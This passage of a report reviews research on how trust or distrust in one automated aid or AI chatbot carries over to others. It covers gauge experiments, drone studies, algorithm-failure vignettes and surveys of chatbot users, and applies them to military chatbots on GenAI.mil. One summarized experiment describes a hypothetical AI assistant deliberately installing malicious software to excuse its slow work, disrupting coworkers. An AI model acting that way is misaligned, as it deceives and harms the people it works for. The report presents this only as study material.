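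Cheng and colleagues gave every model the same search engine, Brave, to make the comparison fair. But Gemini on GenAI.mil draws by default on stored Google results, and some service members worry that these could corrupt its answers, BGR reported. If the three tools search different sources, their accuracy on search questions is likely to differ more than it did in the test, in which case an r of 0.8 is too high.

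Federal Times mentions no test behind the Pentagon's claim that Google Search keeps Gemini's answers accurate. Cheng and colleagues report that, on a set of two-step questions, the Gemini models available when they built the set got 30% right without search and 38% with it. Newer models do much better with search.

Settings are another reason for caution. Most of the researchers queried the models through the vendors' programming interfaces, often with default settings, whereas a tool on the portal adds its own instructions, safeguards and modes. Grok 4 Fast scored 43 points lower than Grok 4 on recall, so choosing a faster model can greatly reduce recall, although the Fast mode in Grok for Government may run a different model. The public scores are thus a better guide to the tasks on which tools can differ widely than to the tool that will do best at them on GenAI.mil.

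None of the tests described here used the GenAI.mil versions of the models, and it is unclear whether anyone has published an accuracy test of those versions. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*, on the August launch, lists the new tools' features, reasoning modes and IL5 accreditation but no accuracy figures. The known checks before launch concerned security, and for ChatGPT Mil they took months, according to Defense One's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

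## Experiments with several automated aids at once

Without published accuracy figures for the tools on GenAI.mil, an officer has to judge each tool's accuracy from her own experience. Psychologists were testing how well people do this long before chatbots existed, usually with a panel of gauges and an automated aid for each gauge. When one aid made mistakes, participants tended to lose some trust in the others too, even though those had made none. In a few later experiments, including one with fighter pilots, participants judged each aid separately.

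### Two gauges, one level of trust

*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes work from the early 1990s by Lee and Moray, whose participants supervised a simulated pasteurization plant. Participants could run each of the plant's three subsystems by hand or leave it to the automation. One subsystem sometimes failed to act, and the other two never failed. Participants could lose trust in the faulty subsystem without losing trust in the others. However, FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a failed attempt in 2021 to repeat a related simulated-plant experiment by Muir and Moray.

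Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, framed the question in the terms that researchers have used since. Under component-specific trust, the operator judges each aid on its own record. Under system-wide trust, she treats all the aids as one unit with a single level of reliability. To find out which of these people do, they had 36 participants track a moving target, as if flying a drone, while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had its own aid, and participants could accept or ignore its advice. The aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, depending on the condition, according to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*

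The design can separate the two kinds of trust because one aid stays perfect while the other's reliability varies. An operator with component-specific trust would follow the perfect aid equally often whether the other aid was right 100% or 75% of the time. An operator with system-wide trust would follow it less often beside the weaker aid, because she would judge both to be about 87.5% reliable, the average of the two. Keller and Rice found the system-wide pattern. Participants formed one overall impression of reliability from both aids, so they trusted a perfect aid less when the other was faulty.

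The experiment left room for other explanations. It had few participants, all from one university, and with only two gauges, a single bad aid made up half the system. An operator who has to monitor a bad aid while doing the tracking task has less attention left for a good one, so she may use the good one differently even if she trusts it fully.

### More gauges, and more information about them

According to Rice and colleagues, Rice and Geels (2010) addressed several of these doubts. They used four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with a faulty aid, and dropped the tracking task. The faulty aid missed real faults instead of raising false alarms. It still affected how participants used the other aids, so neither the workload of flying nor the shortage of good aids can fully explain the effect.

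In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) again used four gauges, with aids that were right either 70% or 100% of the time. They varied the information and feedback that participants received about the aids, and both improved overall performance. However, the rates at which participants agreed with the aids showed that they still followed a largely system-wide strategy. Evidently, knowing that one aid is worse than the others does not stop it from affecting how people use the others.

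Lopez and colleagues describe a study by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw in which drones helped people identify targets and participants received feedback on the performance of every component. Participants did not trust all the components equally, yet one unreliable component still lowered their trust in the reliable ones. Researchers call this the pull-down effect, in which trust falls most in the faulty aid and less in the others. This effect is milder than treating all the aids as identical, and it is probably closer to what people do.

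Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, increased the number of gauges to eight and tested whether the kind of mistake an aid makes matters. One aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven were perfect. The faulty aid either raised false alarms or missed real faults. The researchers separately measured whether people acted when an aid raised an alarm and whether they left a gauge alone while its aid stayed silent. This literature calls the first compliance and the second reliance, a narrower use of "reliance" than usual.

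Both false alarms and misses made people less willing to use the seven perfect aids, but false alarms had the larger effect on both measures. This is a little surprising, because false alarms should mainly make people ignore alarms, and misses should mainly make them distrust silence. False alarms may do more damage because they interrupt the operator and then turn out to be visibly wrong, whereas misses are easier to overlook.

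If people averaged the reliability of the eight aids, the faulty one would lower the average only to about 96%, which would give an operator little reason to change how she used the other seven. Rice and colleagues nevertheless report that people treated the aids as a group regardless of how many there were. People may give a failure more weight than its share of the record, as some models of trust assume.

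### What a single level of trust costs

Lopez and colleagues report that, in a flight simulation by Bean, Rice and Keller, people who used system-wide trust performed worse with every subsystem, whatever its reliability. In other experiments they review, people who used system-wide trust responded more slowly and more often checked aids that did not need checking.

For chatbots, the same habit could cause opposite errors, depending on how many good tools the officer uses alongside the bad one. The invented Tool A is right 95% of the time and Tool B 70%, and checks and missed mistakes have the same costs as before. Suppose the officer also uses Tool C, which is as accurate as Tool A, and gets 100 answers from each tool.

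| Tools | Average accuracy | Accepts every answer | Checks every answer | Checks only Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 82.5% | 1,050 minutes | 1,000 minutes | 650 minutes |
| A, B and C | 86.7% | 1,200 minutes | 1,500 minutes | 800 minutes |

With two tools, the average accuracy is just below the break-even point of 83.3%, so an officer who goes by the average checks everything and loses 350 minutes more than if she had judged the tools separately. Adding a good third tool raises the average above the break-even point, so she accepts everything. She then loses 400 minutes more than necessary, and all 30 of Tool B's mistakes get into her files.

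Real users would probably pool the tools less completely than in this example. The researchers who worked with gauges concentrated on the trust that good aids lose, but the example still shows that a bad aid can also gain undeserved trust.

### Reactions to a failure people only read about

Some researchers asked people to imagine a failure instead of having them monitor gauges. For *System Wide Trust* (2016), Mehta and Rice asked 392 people in India and the United States to imagine being on an airline flight. In one version, the automation that controls the oxygen masks failed, and in the other nothing went wrong. Participants then rated their trust, from −3 to +3, in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat-back screens. They also rated five people, from the pilot to the airline's chief executive. Those who read about the failure gave lower ratings even to devices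 and people that had nothing to do with the masks. With the masks' own rating left out, the failure still accounted for about 18% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis did not explain.

Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2019) reversed the scenario in *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?* Their 400 participants, again from the two countries, read about a plane that began to descend because of a pilot error. Trust in the automated devices fell, as did trust in the rest of the crew and management. With the pilot's rating left out, the comparable figure was 19%.

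Whether such a reaction is a mistake depends on what the failure implies about the other devices. A passenger who hears that the oxygen masks have failed may sensibly suspect that the airline maintains its planes badly. She is inferring something about the quality the devices share, as an officer does when she uses Gemini's record to judge ChatGPT Mil. A pilot's slip is much weaker evidence about the flaps or the seat-back screens. People lowered their ratings in both cases, so they may have been reacting to the event as a whole and not to what it implied about each device.

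Feelings seem to be closely involved in the loss of trust. Among the American participants in the 2019 study, the correlation between reading about the pilot's error and trust in the devices was −0.475. After controlling for how participants felt about the flight, the remaining direct link was only −0.027. The Indian participants showed a weaker version of this pattern (−0.261 and −0.056) and lost less trust. Mehta and colleagues conclude that emotion, not logic, shaped the ratings. But participants rated their feelings and their trust in the same questionnaire, and someone who has lost trust in a plane will also feel bad about flying in it, so the analysis can't show whether the feelings or the loss of trust came first.

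Rice and colleagues looked for traits that make some people more prone to losing trust in working devices when another device fails. They gave 94 American participants the oxygen-mask story and another 120 a story about a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. In both stories, the only trait that predicted how much trust people lost was how negatively they felt when automated devices fail, which explained 21% of the variation in the first story and 18% in the second. Age, gender, income, education and familiarity with automation did not help predict it.

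The data are too limited to show that the effect is widespread whatever a person's background, which is how the researchers interpreted this result. The analysis used only the participants who had read about a failure, roughly 50 for the plane and 60 for the car, and it tested about a dozen traits at once. It could easily have missed a moderate benefit from, say, long experience with automation. The researchers also asked about negative feelings after the story, which may have influenced the answers.

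### When people kept their judgments apart

Before Keller and Rice's paper, Ross (2008) simulated a search-and-rescue mission in an office building in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, with unmanned ground vehicles looking for signs such as an unconscious civilian. Participants adjusted their trust and reliance to how reliable each teammate was, but when they worked with two teammates of different reliability, each one's performance still biased how they judged the other. The size and direction of the bias depended on whether participants believed they were working with two people, two similar robots or two different robots.

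The participants most like defense staff were 13 experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired, in an experiment led by Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that the pilots flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each one, they watched four drones for errors, reported anything unusual and chose one drone to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included an unreliable drone, but its presence did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the reliable drones. The researchers ask in the title of their published study whether the pull-down effect is "overstated."

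That may be true, but 13 participants are too few to establish it. With that sample, a simple paired comparison would miss a drop in trust of half a standard deviation more often than it would detect one. Lyons himself told Dolan that the result needs to be replicated with other samples. The task could also explain part of the result. The pilots had to watch each drone for errors and report them, which is close to being told to judge each drone separately. Few people who use a chatbot for travel claims are asked to monitor it for errors.

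Making the aids more distinct has had mixed results. In one experiment that Lopez and colleagues review, Kluck and colleagues gave half their participants four drones that differed in color, size and wing shape, but those participants pooled their trust just as the others did. Lyons gave the drones different names and suggested different capabilities, with no detectable effect on the pilots, although he thought the scenarios might not have given them enough reason to use the differences. By contrast, when Lopez and colleagues gave each room of a simulated smart home its own voice assistant, trust fell only in the faulty assistant.

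Differences in what the aids do may matter more than differences in how they look. In *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies*, Atchley (2023) had participants supervise three automated tasks that looked different and did different things. When one task became less reliable, trust fell only in that task. Coding errors in another task compromised these findings, so the findings are only suggestive.

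At the other extreme are drones that work as one swarm. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* partly supports the idea of system-wide trust. As more drones stopped working, people thought less of the swarm's ability to find targets and explore terrain. Judging a swarm as a unit is often reasonable, since its members do one job together.

In 2022 Lopez and colleagues wrote that no theory yet predicted when people would judge aids separately. The experiments so far are compatible with the guess that people judge aids as a group when the aids do the same job, and separately when they do different jobs or the task requires attention to each one. This guess rests on a few small studies, and the experiment with voice assistants does not fit it well, because all four assistants did the same job of controlling lights.

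### From gauges to chatbots

If that guess is right, users might pool their trust in the three chatbots on GenAI.mil, because the chatbots do the same kind of work, sit behind one login and carry the same accreditation. Unlike the aids on a gauge panel, the chatbots have different names, vendors and reputations, but different names and looks did not reliably keep trust separate in the drone experiments.

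A gauge aid gives a yes-or-no answer, and the operator can often learn soon afterwards whether it was right, so each event adds clear evidence about that particular aid. A chatbot's answer about travel rules may contain ten statements, nine of them correct, and the mistake may be discovered weeks later or never. Participants in the gauge experiments therefore had a much better chance than the officer to learn how reliable each aid was, yet they still let one aid affect their trust in the others. The officer will find it harder to judge each chatbot separately, even if she tries.

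But distrust can't spread from a mistake that nobody notices. In everyday use, the officer is likely to lose trust in all the chatbots after a few conspicuous failures, such as when one cites a regulation that she finds does not exist. This resembles a false alarm, since the tool reported something that wasn't there, while an answer that leaves out an important exception resembles a miss. If the comparison holds, invented content in one chatbot should damage trust in the others more than omissions do. Distrust might then spread more easily from Gemini 3 Pro than from GPT-5, because Gemini 3 Pro contradicted the facts more often in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, although nobody appears to have tested this.

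All the gauges stayed on the panel, so operators could still see evidence about an aid they ignored, whereas an officer who stops opening a chatbot no longer sees its output. The gauge experiments were also short, so they can't show whether pooled distrust fades over months of use or becomes a habit.

These experiments are also a poor guide to how much of the spread of distrust from one chatbot to another is a mistake. The researchers set each aid's reliability themselves, so a fault in one aid was no evidence about the next, and they could reasonably count any spread of distrust as an error. Commercial chatbots have much in common, especially on search questions, so a failure in one is some evidence about the others. An officer who trusts ChatGPT Mil a little less after Gemini fails on a difficult search question is therefore reasoning well, at least until she has a record of ChatGPT Mil's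 own answers. An experiment with chatbots would have to compare the change in users' trust with the change that the tools' records justify.

A gauge aid does only one job, so a participant's experience of it applied directly to the next reading. An officer using several chatbots must keep a separate record for each chatbot on each kind of task. Three chatbots and five kinds of task require fifteen records, compared with eight in the largest gauge experiment.

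The gauge experiments mostly placed one faulty aid among perfect ones from the start, so they mainly show good aids losing trust. Defense staff knew Gemini long before the other two tools arrived, and their more serious mistake may be to accept a new tool's answers because of Gemini's record. A test closer to their situation would have participants work with one good aid for several weeks, add a weaker one without comment, and count how many of its mistakes they accept.

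## Experiments on how one AI system's errors affect trust in another

An officer can lose trust in a chatbot because of an unrelated system's errors, for example after reading that another agency's software wrongly cut people's benefits or hearing from a colleague that Grok invented a regulation. Researchers have mostly studied this by giving people a short story about an AI failure and asking what they now expect of a different system. In other experiments, people worked with a single AI system for up to about an hour while researchers tracked their trust across different kinds of tasks.

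### When another state's algorithm fails

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, 205 people read a news story based on a real case in Arkansas, where the state recalculated the needs of a woman with cerebral palsy and cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had done the recalculation, and half read that a person had. The first group then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm working for Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, and the second group rated a person working for Kentucky. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

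This is a modest gap. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random reader of the algorithm story would have given a higher rating than a random reader of the other story about 60% of the time, and 50% would mean no difference at all. But the gap kept appearing when the researchers changed the topic and the participants:

| Topic of the story | Participants | Expected failure of another algorithm | Expected failure of another person |
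|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social Security benefits | 300 people, representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Checks for benefit fraud | 202 technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 |

The technology workers, who had trained or worked in computing or high technology, showed the same gap as everyone else. In the experiment on unemployment benefits, participants also took a 16-question test of their knowledge of AI and algorithms. High scorers generalized from an algorithm's failure as much as low scorers did. A general course on how AI works may therefore do little to stop an officer from blaming one tool for another's mistakes. However, Longoni and colleagues point out that their test did not cover everyday experience with AI products, and the officer has months of such experience.

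Feelings about technology mattered more than knowledge. In another experiment, 400 people rated their discomfort with new technology on a five-point scale before reading a story. Those who scored below about 3.2 showed no reliable gap between algorithms and people. Above that level, the gap grew with discomfort. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that staff already uneasy about AI would react most strongly to a reported failure elsewhere.

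### Why a failure counts against other systems

Longoni and colleagues explain the gap by how alike algorithms seem to people. People tend to see members of groups they don't belong to as more alike than members of their own group, and they see algorithms as outsiders. If all algorithms seem alike, people will readily expect one algorithm's fault to appear in another, but they are less likely to expect a clerk in Kentucky to be careless because one in Arkansas was.

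The experiment on unemployment benefits gave some support for this. Participants rated how similar the algorithms (or the people) doing this work in different states were likely to be, averaging 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. Perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 points of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure. But participants gave these ratings after judging the second algorithm or person, so some may have been justifying their earlier answer.

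A further experiment, with 403 participants, is more convincing because the researchers varied how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants read an extra note saying that states rely on different contractors and that their algorithms "share very few similarities." Participants who did not read the note rated the chance of failure at 5.28 for another algorithm and 4.39 for another person. Those who read it gave ratings of 4.64 and 4.45, which were not reliably different. If people had disliked algorithms in general or held them to a higher standard, the gap should have appeared in both groups.

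The note may have left some distrust. It lowered the rating for another algorithm to roughly the rating for another person, which was itself above the middle of the scale. None of these experiments included a group that read about no failure, so they can't show how much the stories raised expectations of failure. The note also came close to telling participants what to conclude.

A note like that would be partly false on GenAI.mil. State agencies buy their algorithms from different contractors or build them in-house, so Longoni and colleagues have reason to think that a failure in one state is weak evidence about the algorithms in another. The leading commercial chatbots have more in common, especially on search questions, so an officer who believed that the three tools shared almost nothing would ignore useful evidence. An accurate note would have to list the tasks on which they differ,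 and Longoni and colleagues did not test a note that specific.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. They ran four experiments in different contexts, each comparing an AI system's error with a similar human error. In all four, people generalized more broadly from the AI's error, apparently because they believed that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. The abstract doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect.

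This belief readily explains why people expect the same system to fail again, but not so well why they expect a different system to fail, unless they also assume that the two have the same faults. Perceived inflexibility may therefore add to perceived sameness as an explanation without replacing it. An officer who holds both beliefs might keep doubting ChatGPT Mil because of a mistake that Google had already corrected in Gemini.

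*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024), a short conference paper, describes a survey experiment meant to test whether one algorithm's poor performance makes people avoid unrelated ones. Participants get help from algorithms on several tasks. The proposed cause is "human-AI collective efficacy," which seems to mean a person's belief in what people and AI can achieve together. Biswas and colleagues cite the paper as showing that the effect occurs and that this belief helps to cause it. However, the abstract describes these only as aims and reports no sample size or results, so the paper is weak evidence for now. If the explanation is right, telling staff how the tools differ would not help much, because one tool's failure would have reduced their confidence in working with any AI.

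### Human oversight and brand names

Longoni and colleagues also tested whether a human check would stop distrust from spreading. Their 304 participants read that Michigan had miscalculated most of its disability benefits. When an algorithm had made the mistakes and Ohio planned to use an algorithm too, participants rated the chance that Ohio would make wrong calculations at 5.39. When Ohio's algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision, the rating was 4.30, close to the 4.60 from participants who read that people did the calculations in both states.

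The researchers conclude that oversight eliminates the effect. But a calculation that someone checks should contain fewer mistakes, so participants could have lowered their ratings without trusting the algorithm itself more. On GenAI.mil, the officer is usually the one who checks the answer, so it doesn't help her to know that a human will look at it. Her commander may trust a memo more because she has supposedly reviewed it, even if she accepted every line.

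Another experiment, with 299 participants, bears on whether vendor names keep one tool's errors from affecting trust in another. Some participants read that a brand had miscalculated unemployment benefits, and others read the same about an algorithm or a person. Their rating of the chance that another brand would fail was 4.21, compared with 5.14 for another algorithm and 4.46 for another person. So participants did not generalize much from one brand to the next. However, they believed that humans had made most of the brand's decisions. Users of Gemini and Grok know that an AI system writes the answers, so they may think of the tools as algorithms first and as Google's or xAI's products second.

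### One chatbot's misconduct

An AI system's failure can also be moral. An officer who thinks chatbots are accurate could still hold the public Grok's offensive output against all of them. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) used two experiments to test whether moral judgments of one AI spread to others.

In the first experiment, 720 people in the United States read about an assistant at work, either a chatbot or a person, that did calculations, searched for information and wrote summaries. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its coworkers' jobs. In the other, it installed ordinary software by the standard procedure. This second version gave the experiment a comparison group that read about no wrongdoing, which Longoni and colleagues lacked.

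Participants who read about the sabotage thought worse of that assistant and of its whole group, whether chatbots or human personal assistants. They judged the group more likely to act immorally, less likely to act morally and less deserving of moral concern. The effect on the group did not differ significantly between chatbots and human assistants.

The second experiment, with 684 participants, gave the assistant a name and described it only as an AI or a human. Participants then rated AIs and humans in general. One AI's misconduct still lowered their opinion of all AIs, but one person's misconduct no longer lowered their opinion of all humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans, which fits Longoni and colleagues' explanation. In both sets of experiments, the difference between AI and people depended on the setting. People also generalized about human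 assistants when the group was narrow and its members did the same job.

The second experiment suggests that giving a chatbot its own name is not enough to keep its misconduct from affecting how people judge other chatbots, which is consistent with the drone experiments. But deliberate sabotage is very different from an ordinary wrong answer, and participants rated the chatbots' character rather than their accuracy. An officer who finds Grok's public remarks offensive might think worse of all chatbots and still use ChatGPT Mil to look up a hotel rate.

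### Trust carried from task to task

People who only read a story cannot find out how well the second system performs. Biswas and colleagues let 240 adults in the United States see an AI's performance for themselves, though they used only one assistant. Participants checked sentences for grammar mistakes, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten items in each task. On every item, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and varied the order of the tasks.

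Participants carried their opinions over to the next task. A participant whose final estimate of the AI's accuracy on one task was ten points higher than another's started the next task with an estimate three to four points higher, depending on the statistical model. In the formula for an untried tool, this corresponds to an r of 0.3 to 0.4 between unrelated tasks. Participants also took the task into account. Relative to their previous estimates, they started about seven points higher on travel and nine points higher on pictures than on grammar.

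Some of this carryover may come from stable differences between people, since an optimist will give high estimates on every task. The main analysis allowed for such differences, but with only two transitions per person it can't fully remove their effect. The random order provides better evidence. The assistant's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate, but only when the analysis left out what participants had come to believe about that accuracy. People evidently carried over their impression of the AI's accuracy, which didn't always match its actual accuracy.

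The effect on what people did was probably smaller. In the researchers' model, an estimate ten points higher raised the odds of letting the AI answer by somewhat less than 20%. Suppose an officer's estimate is 40 points higher after a good task than after a bad one, and 12 to 16 of those points carry over to the next task. If she would otherwise let the AI answer half of her first questions on that task, she would now let it answer about 55% to 57%. This shift matters if she uses the tool every day, but it would be hard to notice in a single decision.

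Slow learning makes the carryover more expensive. The officer who gave Tool B the record of Tool A needed 18 checked answers before her expected estimate fell below the break-even accuracy. If she moved only half as far after each answer, as these participants did, she would need about 50, which would take more than four hours of checking instead of one and a half. (The experiment ran for only ten items per task, so nobody knows whether people stay this slow over 50.)

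In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed participants an AI system's answers to 60 questions, along with its stated confidence in each answer. For each question, participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgment, and then learned the result. The questions had invented premises, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge or look up the answers.

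For some participants, the system gave five confidently wrong answers in a row after the tenth question. They bet about five cents on average, compared with seven in the group without this run of errors. They also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, at 78% compared with 89%. Over the last 20 questions, long after the system's confidence had become a good guide again, they still bet 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 in the other group. A single confident mistake had no statistically clear effect.

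In a further test, the system answered both trivia and math questions but made confident mistakes on only one type. Participants could see which type each question was, yet their bets fell by 0.94 cents on the type with the mistakes and by 0.53 cents on the other. As with the gauges, participants only partly separated their trust in the two types of answer.

Bets also reflect caution. Someone who has just lost money five times may bet less on anything, even if her opinion of the system's math has not changed. The researchers acknowledge other differences from daily use. Their participants answered questions in one sitting, but people who use a tool in bursts may forget a bad run between sessions.

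An officer who sees Gemini make confident mistakes about supply tables will probably also check its answers about travel rules more often. Neither experiment shows how she would then treat ChatGPT Mil on either task, because participants always knew they were dealing with the same system. People have more reason to judge different tools separately, but two tools doing the same task may seem more closely related than one tool doing two tasks.

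### Easy mistakes and hard successes

How far the loss of trust from a mistake spreads also depends on the kind of mistake. A spelling mistake in a common word is much weaker evidence about a chatbot's ability to summarize a contract than about a colleague's. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge AI as if it found the same tasks hard that people do, and so read too much into its failures on tasks people find easy and its successes on tasks people find hard.

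One study used 414 school math problems. ChatGPT 3.5, an old model even when the paper appeared, got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. Its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found a problem, but participants who predicted its results expected it to do worse on problems that people found hard. For every ten-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, they lowered their estimate for ChatGPT by about three points, while participants who predicted another person's results lowered theirs by 6.5. After seeing ChatGPT fail a problem, participants lowered their expectations for a different problem more if the failed one was easy for people. After seeing it succeed, they raised their expectations more if the solved problem was hard for people.

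In a second experiment, participants chose 60 times between a human and an AI for easy and hard problems, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both kinds, while humans were right 78% of the time on the easy problems and 23% on the hard ones. The best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. On ten problems of each kind, this would get about 14.4 right, compared with 13.2 for always using the AI and 10.1 for always using humans.

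When the AI had a name and a conversational style, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box." The groups were small, at 59 and 58 people, and the researchers had chosen the success rates to make overuse likely. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with Hegseth's advice to treat AI as a teammate. Staff who think of a tool as a colleague may expect it to be good at related tasks because it is good at one, as a colleague would be.

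This way of thinking could also mislead someone choosing among several chatbots. A user who treats ability as a single quantity would expect the chatbot that does best on one hard task to be best at everything. An officer who saw Gemini answer a difficult factual question that Grok got wrong would then use Gemini for documents as well. The leading model changed from task to task in the published tests, so that could easily be the wrong choice. Dreyfuss and Raux compared an AI with people and did not test choices between two AI systems, but their theory assumes that a user ranks whatever she is comparing in the same order on every task. People do limit such inferences when subjects seem unrelated. Dreyfuss and Raux note that participants in a study by Vafa and colleagues generalized from math to physics but not to literature.

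They also tested whether strange mistakes reduce trust in a tool more than understandable ones, using Dewey, a real chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had given useless answers. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, an understandable mistake, or advice on brands of baby food, a strange one. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

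Those who saw the stranger mistakes lost more trust, and 39% of them chose to receive a link to the chatbot rather than to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable mistakes. This is one of the few results about what people did with a real tool afterwards. Later, 1.3% of one group and 3.3% of the other used Dewey, which is only about six and fifteen people.

A single strange answer from a usually accurate chatbot may be enough to make the officer switch to a weaker one whose mistakes sound more reasonable. She would also be less likely to notice the weaker tool's mistakes, because she would have little reason to check answers that sound reasonable. How often a tool fails also matters. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 people use an AI tool that got 10%, 30% or 50% of its diagrams wrong,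 and those who saw more errors used it less.

### Expectations, choices and successes

None of these experiments measures whether a chatbot's mistake changes what a person accepts from a second chatbot they are also using. The experiments with two systems mostly record participants' ratings after a story, while those that record choices with money or effort at stake involve only one system.

People's ratings don't always match their choices. Longoni and colleagues came closest to measuring behavior when they asked participants whether they would apply for benefits or file a consumer complaint if they needed to. In all three experiments, people were less willing to do so after an algorithm's failure than after a person's. The largest difference was about one point on a seven-point scale, among parents asked about family assistance. But the expectation that the second algorithm would make mistakes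 accounted for only 24% to 30% of the difference in willingness. The rest may reflect a preference for having a person decide one's benefits, which participants could have held before the experiment.

The setting also matters because people who depend on a state agency can't choose whether an algorithm handles their claim, and they may never learn whether its calculation was right. The officer, by contrast, can test ChatGPT Mil on a question whose answer she knows. A few minutes of such checks would give her better evidence about it than any news story about another system, so a story should matter most before she first opens the tool, mainly by putting her off trying it.

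Most of this research also compares people's reactions to AI failures with their reactions to human failures, which does not show whether the reactions to AI are excessive. People who expect more trouble from a second algorithm than from a second clerk may be overreacting to the algorithm, or they may be too generous to clerks who had the same poor training. For chatbots, the proper standard is how well one tool's record predicts another's. By that standard, the same loss of trust in other tools could be about right after a failed search answer but too much after a failed image question.

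For an officer who comes to the new chatbots from Gemini, success matters more than failure, but the experiments described here did not test whether good results from one AI system make people rely more on a different one. The perceived sameness explanation implies that they should, because systems that seem alike should seem to share strengths as well as faults. Manoli and colleagues mention research on people in which a good experience with one member of another group often improves opinions of the whole group. Within a single system, Biswas and colleagues found that high estimates carried over from task to task, and Dreyfuss and Raux found that an AI's success on a hard problem raised expectations for other problems.

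An AI system's successes may affect trust in other systems less than its failures do. People often notice and remember mistakes, whereas they expect correct answers. News stories rarely cover an algorithm that calculated benefits correctly, so trust based on success would have to come from the officer's own use.

The experiment by Biswas and colleagues could test this if one group switched to a weaker assistant under another vendor's name after the first ten items of the same task, while a second group used only the weaker assistant. If the first group relied on the weaker assistant more than the second group did, the difference would come from the first assistant's earlier success.

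## Studies of people who consult several chatbots

Researchers have begun to study how civilians use several chatbots side by side. The participants were students, office staff, trivia players and paid online workers, so the results apply to defense staff only by analogy. But many of them judged chatbots they used for their own work, whereas participants in earlier experiments watched gauges or read stories about failures.

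### A university's chatbot and ChatGPT

The closest civilian parallel to using ChatGPT Mil alongside the public ChatGPT comes from a large public university in Germany, which introduced its own chatbot in late 2024. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 526 of the university's students and employees in spring 2025. Of these, 116 used both the university's chatbot and ChatGPT at least once a month and answered the same questions about each.

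Both chatbots ran OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. The university's chatbot differed mainly in its interface, which carried the university's logo and colors and showed how much of the monthly allowance was left. It warned about false answers only on the login page, while ChatGPT shows a warning below every chat. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | University chatbot | ChatGPT |
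|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| Hallucinations noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 |
| Caution about hallucinations | 4.18 | 4.13 |
| Usefulness | 4.01 | 3.98 |

The differences are statistically significant in the first three rows but not in the last two. People trusted the university's chatbot more, worried less about its privacy and thought it made things up less, but they found the two chatbots equally useful.

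The belief about privacy was well founded, because the university kept chats out of model training, processed the data within the EU and limited access to its own network. It is less certain that users knew this. On a five-question test about the chatbot, 22% of those who used both got everything right and 15% got nothing right. Some of them may have guessed correctly from the logo that privacy was good.

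The researchers' tests did not support the users who thought the university's chatbot was more accurate than ChatGPT. On 50 questions that tend to provoke false answers, the university's chatbot gave 25 wrong answers and ChatGPT gave 19, a difference that could easily be chance. In a test of recognizing invented answers, the two scored almost the same, at 72% and 70%.

Hannig and colleagues suspect that the logo and the missing warning made people less alert to mistakes. A survey can't show this, and other explanations are possible. For example, participants used ChatGPT more often and for more private purposes, which gave them more chances to notice its mistakes. Among people who used only one of the chatbots, trust also did not differ by chatbot, although privacy concerns and noticed hallucinations did.

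People who trusted the university more also trusted both chatbots more, including ChatGPT. The researchers think some people may simply be more trusting in general. This complicates any attempt to measure trust transfer on GenAI.mil, because an officer who rates Gemini and Grok similarly may be a trusting person whose trust in one chatbot has not affected their trust in the other.

An officer who uses ChatGPT Mil at work and ChatGPT at home is in much the same position as these participants. The department's branding could lead her to believe that the work version protects her data better, which is true, and that it makes fewer mistakes, for which she has no evidence. The study is less useful for predicting how she would compare the three tools on the portal, since all of them carry the same official endorsement.

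### How people choose among chatbots

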